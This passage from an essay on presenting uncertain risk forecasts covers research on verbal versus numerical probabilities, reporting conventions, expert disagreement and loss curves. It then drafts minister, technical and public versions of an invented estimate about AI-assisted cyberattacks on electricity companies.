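Some of the extra caution may come from the difference between the numbers and what the words meant to people. The researchers replaced each word with the midpoint of its range on a seven-part scale. By that rule, "unlikely" becomes 35%, more than twice the 16% that people usually take it to mean. An officer who reads of a 35% chance of harming civilians has more reason to hesitate than one who reads that harm is "unlikely". The experiment is still good evidence against the fear that numbers make officials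 reckless.

Numbers caused more problems when people had to produce the estimates themselves. In a second experiment, officials judged statements about world affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Those who answered in percentages were on average 26 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 19 for those who chose from a list of words, and their errors were 14% larger. The least accurate participants accounted for most of the difference in error. Among the more accurate half, accuracy was about the same with either format.

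*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a larger study, found no meaningful difference between estimates given in words and in numbers. It analysed more than 60,000 estimates from 1,894 officials, most of them military officers, from over 40 countries. The officials were badly overconfident in both formats. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true less than 60% of the time, and 68% of the officials would have scored better by answering 50% to everything.

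Before the test, some officials spent about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants. This reduced their average error score from 0.291 to 0.274, where lower is better. That is a real improvement for so little effort, but they would have scored 0.25 by answering 50% every time. A report on AI-assisted cybercrime could include a similar page on how past forecasts of cybercrime turned out, but no such record exists for human extinction.

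### Reporting conventions

Organisations have developed several conventions for reporting uncertain risks. Here is roughly how four of these conventions would apply to a 5% chance of losing control of AI, if the evidence were weak.

| Convention | Likely wording |
|---|---|
| UN climate panel | "Very unlikely", with low confidence |
| US intelligence | On the border between "almost no chance" and "very unlikely" |
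| Bands spanning a factor of ten | Between 1% and 10% |
| Description of expert opinion | Some experts think it implausible and others think it likely |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses one scale for likelihood and another for confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. This distinguishes a well-measured 5% from a guess of 5%, a distinction that decision makers badly need for AI risk. But "very unlikely, with low confidence" could mean that the true risk is probably even lower or that it might be 30%, so analysts should state which they mean.

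Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Friedman and Zeckhauser that divides confidence into three parts: how good the evidence is, how much reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information could change the estimate. Stating the three separately would avoid most of the ambiguity about what "confidence" means.

Words with fixed probability ranges are quick to read and suit officials who dislike percentages, but organisations define them differently. "Very unlikely" means 0% to 10% in a climate report and 5% to 20% in an American intelligence report. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's guide had 34 terms. Such scales are also imprecise for small probabilities, where many estimates of AI catastrophe fall. In the climate report, "very unlikely" covers both 2% and 9%, and the American scale has no term for anything below 1%.

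Wisakanto and colleagues prefer wide numerical bands for events without precedent, because assessors can't justify anything more exact. Two experts who say 3% and 6% have no reason to argue, since both estimates fall in the 1% to 10% band. But 1.1% and 9% also share that band, while 0.9% and 1.1% fall in different ones. The bands also become very wide when a model combines them. Multiplying three probabilities that are each between 10% and 100% gives a result between 0.1% and 100%. The company described earlier, which should buy its safeguard if the risk is above 2%, could not decide from an estimate of "1% to 10%".

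The International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts write for some 30 governments, has presented expert opinion in words rather than numbers. Its first edition, in January 2025, said that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. This conveys the disagreement without inventing a consensus. But a reader can't put "implausible" into a calculation, and nobody can check later whether the experts who used the word were right.

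For a contested risk without precedent, readers would probably benefit most from a range for each group of experts, the group's main reason, and a plain sentence about the evidence. An exact figure is worth adding when a decision depends on it.

### Showing disagreement

Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was there at 60%, while other analysts said 40%, according to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014). President Obama later described it as "a 55-45 situation". The disagreement made no difference if the raid was worth attempting at anything above 30%. But if the raid required a 50% chance, the president had to know why the analysts disagreed, and a single blended figure would have left that out.

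A single average or range is more misleading when experts fall into two camps. Suppose a government asks twelve specialists for the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack on an electricity company will do more than $1 billion of damage in the country by the end of 2029. Eight say 1% to 2%, because they expect companies to fix security weaknesses quickly. The other four don't expect this, and say 10% to 14%. The average is 5%, which nobody answered. A range of "1% to 14%" is little better, since it suggests that the truth is probably in the middle.

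The government is considering a rule that would make companies fix known weaknesses within 30 days, at a cost of $10 million. The specialists estimate how much the rule would reduce the risk. The last column is based on damage of $1 billion per attack.

| Group | Average risk now | With the rule | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight who expect quick repairs | 1.5% | 1% | $5 million |
| Four who don't | 12% | 4% | $80 million |
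| All twelve | 5% | 2% | $30 million |

The rule saves much more than it costs if the four are right, but costs twice what it saves if the eight are right. A presenter should therefore show every answer as a dot on a line, label the two clusters with their reasons, and say what evidence would favour one over the other, which here would be records of how long companies take to make repairs. The report should also include the average, because someone who has to decide today and trusts all twelve equally should use it.

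### Ranges, curves and interactive models

A range is enough when there is one event and one decision, especially if the presenter marks the point where the decision would change. For harms that vary greatly in size, a curve showing the chance of exceeding each level of loss is more useful. To draw one, a modeller simulates the three years 10,000 times and records the damage from the worst attack in each run. If that damage exceeds $1 billion in 500 runs, the curve passes through 5% at $1 billion. The points below, from two such curves, are invented.

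| Damage from the worst attack | Chance without the rule | Chance with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100 million | 20% | 12% |
| Over $1 billion | 5% | 2% |
| Over $10 billion | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The table shows that the rule barely reduces the chance of the very largest attacks, which neither the 5% nor the average loss would reveal. An insurer or a finance ministry would want to know this. But the far end of the curve is the least reliable part, and a smooth line makes every part look equally reliable. Drawing a separate curve for each group of experts would help show where the line is mostly guesswork.

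An interactive model suits people who dispute the assumptions and have an hour to spend on them. In California, environmental groups, oil companies and fishermen argued for decades about what to do with old oil platforms. A shared computer model helped them focus on particular assumptions and options, and 20 of the 22 organisations involved then agreed on a plan, which became state law. They had a definite set of options to compare, which people arguing about AI risk often lack. Users of an interactive model can also move the sliders until they get the answer they wanted. Publishing default values, with a reason for each, makes it easier to see when somebody has done this.

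### Why officials leave forecasts unused

Even well-presented forecasts often have little influence. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) draws on interviews with national security professionals about why American intelligence agencies had not made systematic use of prediction markets and similar methods, which often beat traditional analysis. The paper identifies three main obstacles: bureaucratic politics, decision makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and a lack of knowledge. More accurate forecasts would not remove these obstacles.

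*Why forecasting fails decision makers*, an essay by a former UK Treasury official, describes similar problems in government. The author worked with ministers who could not read a graph properly, and says that senior officials would probably send back a briefing containing a bare percentage as too technical. Senior officials often didn't know which risks to ask about, while forecasters spent weeks refining the wording of questions that nobody in government had asked. Both Britain and the United States closed internal forecasting platforms. This is one person's account, and the author has a stake, having unsuccessfully sought funding for workshops for officials. But the interviews support the same conclusion, that decision makers often have little use for a probability alone.

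The essay's most useful suggestion is to use numbers to expose disagreement. Two officials can both call an outcome "likely" and leave a meeting thinking they agree. If one writes down 55% and the other 95%, they will have to discuss why they differ. That discussion can improve the final advice to the minister even if neither figure appears in it.

Official spending forecasts have had problems too, although they are in pounds, not probabilities. The UK's National Audit Office (NAO) found weak forecasting in more than 70 of its reports after 2010, and analysts told it they felt pressure to produce supportive forecasts rather than realistic ones. Government Business' *Making savings through smart forecasting* reports that only 39% of analysts thought senior managers used forecasts effectively, and more than a quarter said managers didn't understand what forecasts meant. A clearer chart might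 help managers understand a forecast, but it wouldn't reduce the pressure on analysts. Publishing the estimate before ministers announce a policy would do more to reduce it.

### One estimate for three readers

Suppose the first draft of the report on the electricity companies says: "Our model finds a 5% risk of a catastrophic AI-enabled cyberattack." For the minister, it could become:

> You need to decide whether to require electricity companies to fix known security weaknesses within 30 days, which would cost them about $10 million. Without the rule, an AI-assisted attack could do more than $1 billion of damage here by the end of 2029. Eight of our twelve specialists put the chance at 1% to 2%, because they expect companies to fix the weaknesses quickly anyway. The other four put it at 10% to 14%. The rule is well worth its cost if the four are right, but not if the eight are. Companies'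 repair records would help settle which group is right, and we could have them in three months. If you must decide now, the average of the estimates favours the rule.

The decision comes first because a probability is of little use to a minister unless it bears on a decision. The word "catastrophic" is left out because readers could take it to mean anything from a power cut to extinction. The views of the two groups replace the 5% figure, which none of the specialists believed, and the groups' reasons point to something the government can check and change. The minister needs to know that waiting is an option, but not how the model works.

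The regulator's technical staff have to be able to challenge the estimate, so their version is longer and drier:

> Twelve specialists estimated the probability of at least one AI-assisted cyberattack on an electricity company causing over $1 billion of repair costs and lost output in this country between January 2027 and December 2029. They assumed that current rules would stay in place and no new ones would be added, and they answered separately after a discussion. The mean estimate was 5% and the median was 2%. Individual answers ranged from 1% to 14%, which is the full spread of opinion, not a confidence interval. No attack of this size has occurred here. The assumption that matters most is how quickly companies make repairs. Each specialist's answers and reasons are attached, along with the loss curves with and without the rule and the model with its default settings.

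The exact definition lets the staff determine later whether the event happened. They get both the mean and the median because the gap between them shows the split in the panel. The note on the range is there so that nobody mistakes it for a statistical margin of error. The staff can use the individual answers to recalculate the mean and median without a specialist they distrust.

The public version has to work for someone who reads it once:

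> Criminals or foreign states could use AI to attack our electricity companies. We asked twelve specialists how likely such an attack is to cause more than $1 billion of damage by the end of 2029. Eight said the chance was 1% to 2%, and four said 10% to 14%. These estimates are judgements, because no attack this large has happened here. The specialists disagree mainly about how quickly companies will fix weaknesses in their systems. The government is considering a rule that would require companies to fix them within 30 days.

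This version drops the mean, the median and the curves but keeps both sets of numbers, because the trust experiments give little reason to hide them. It explains where the uncertainty comes from instead of saying that "there is some uncertainty", the kind of caveat that lowered trust most. It also describes what the government might do, so that people don't see the risk as something they can only worry about.

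*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least. This can help a campaigner win support, but the test measured how much the messages moved people and didn't measure how well they understood the risk. A government that chose its examples this way would be campaigning for the rule after promising to explain the risk.
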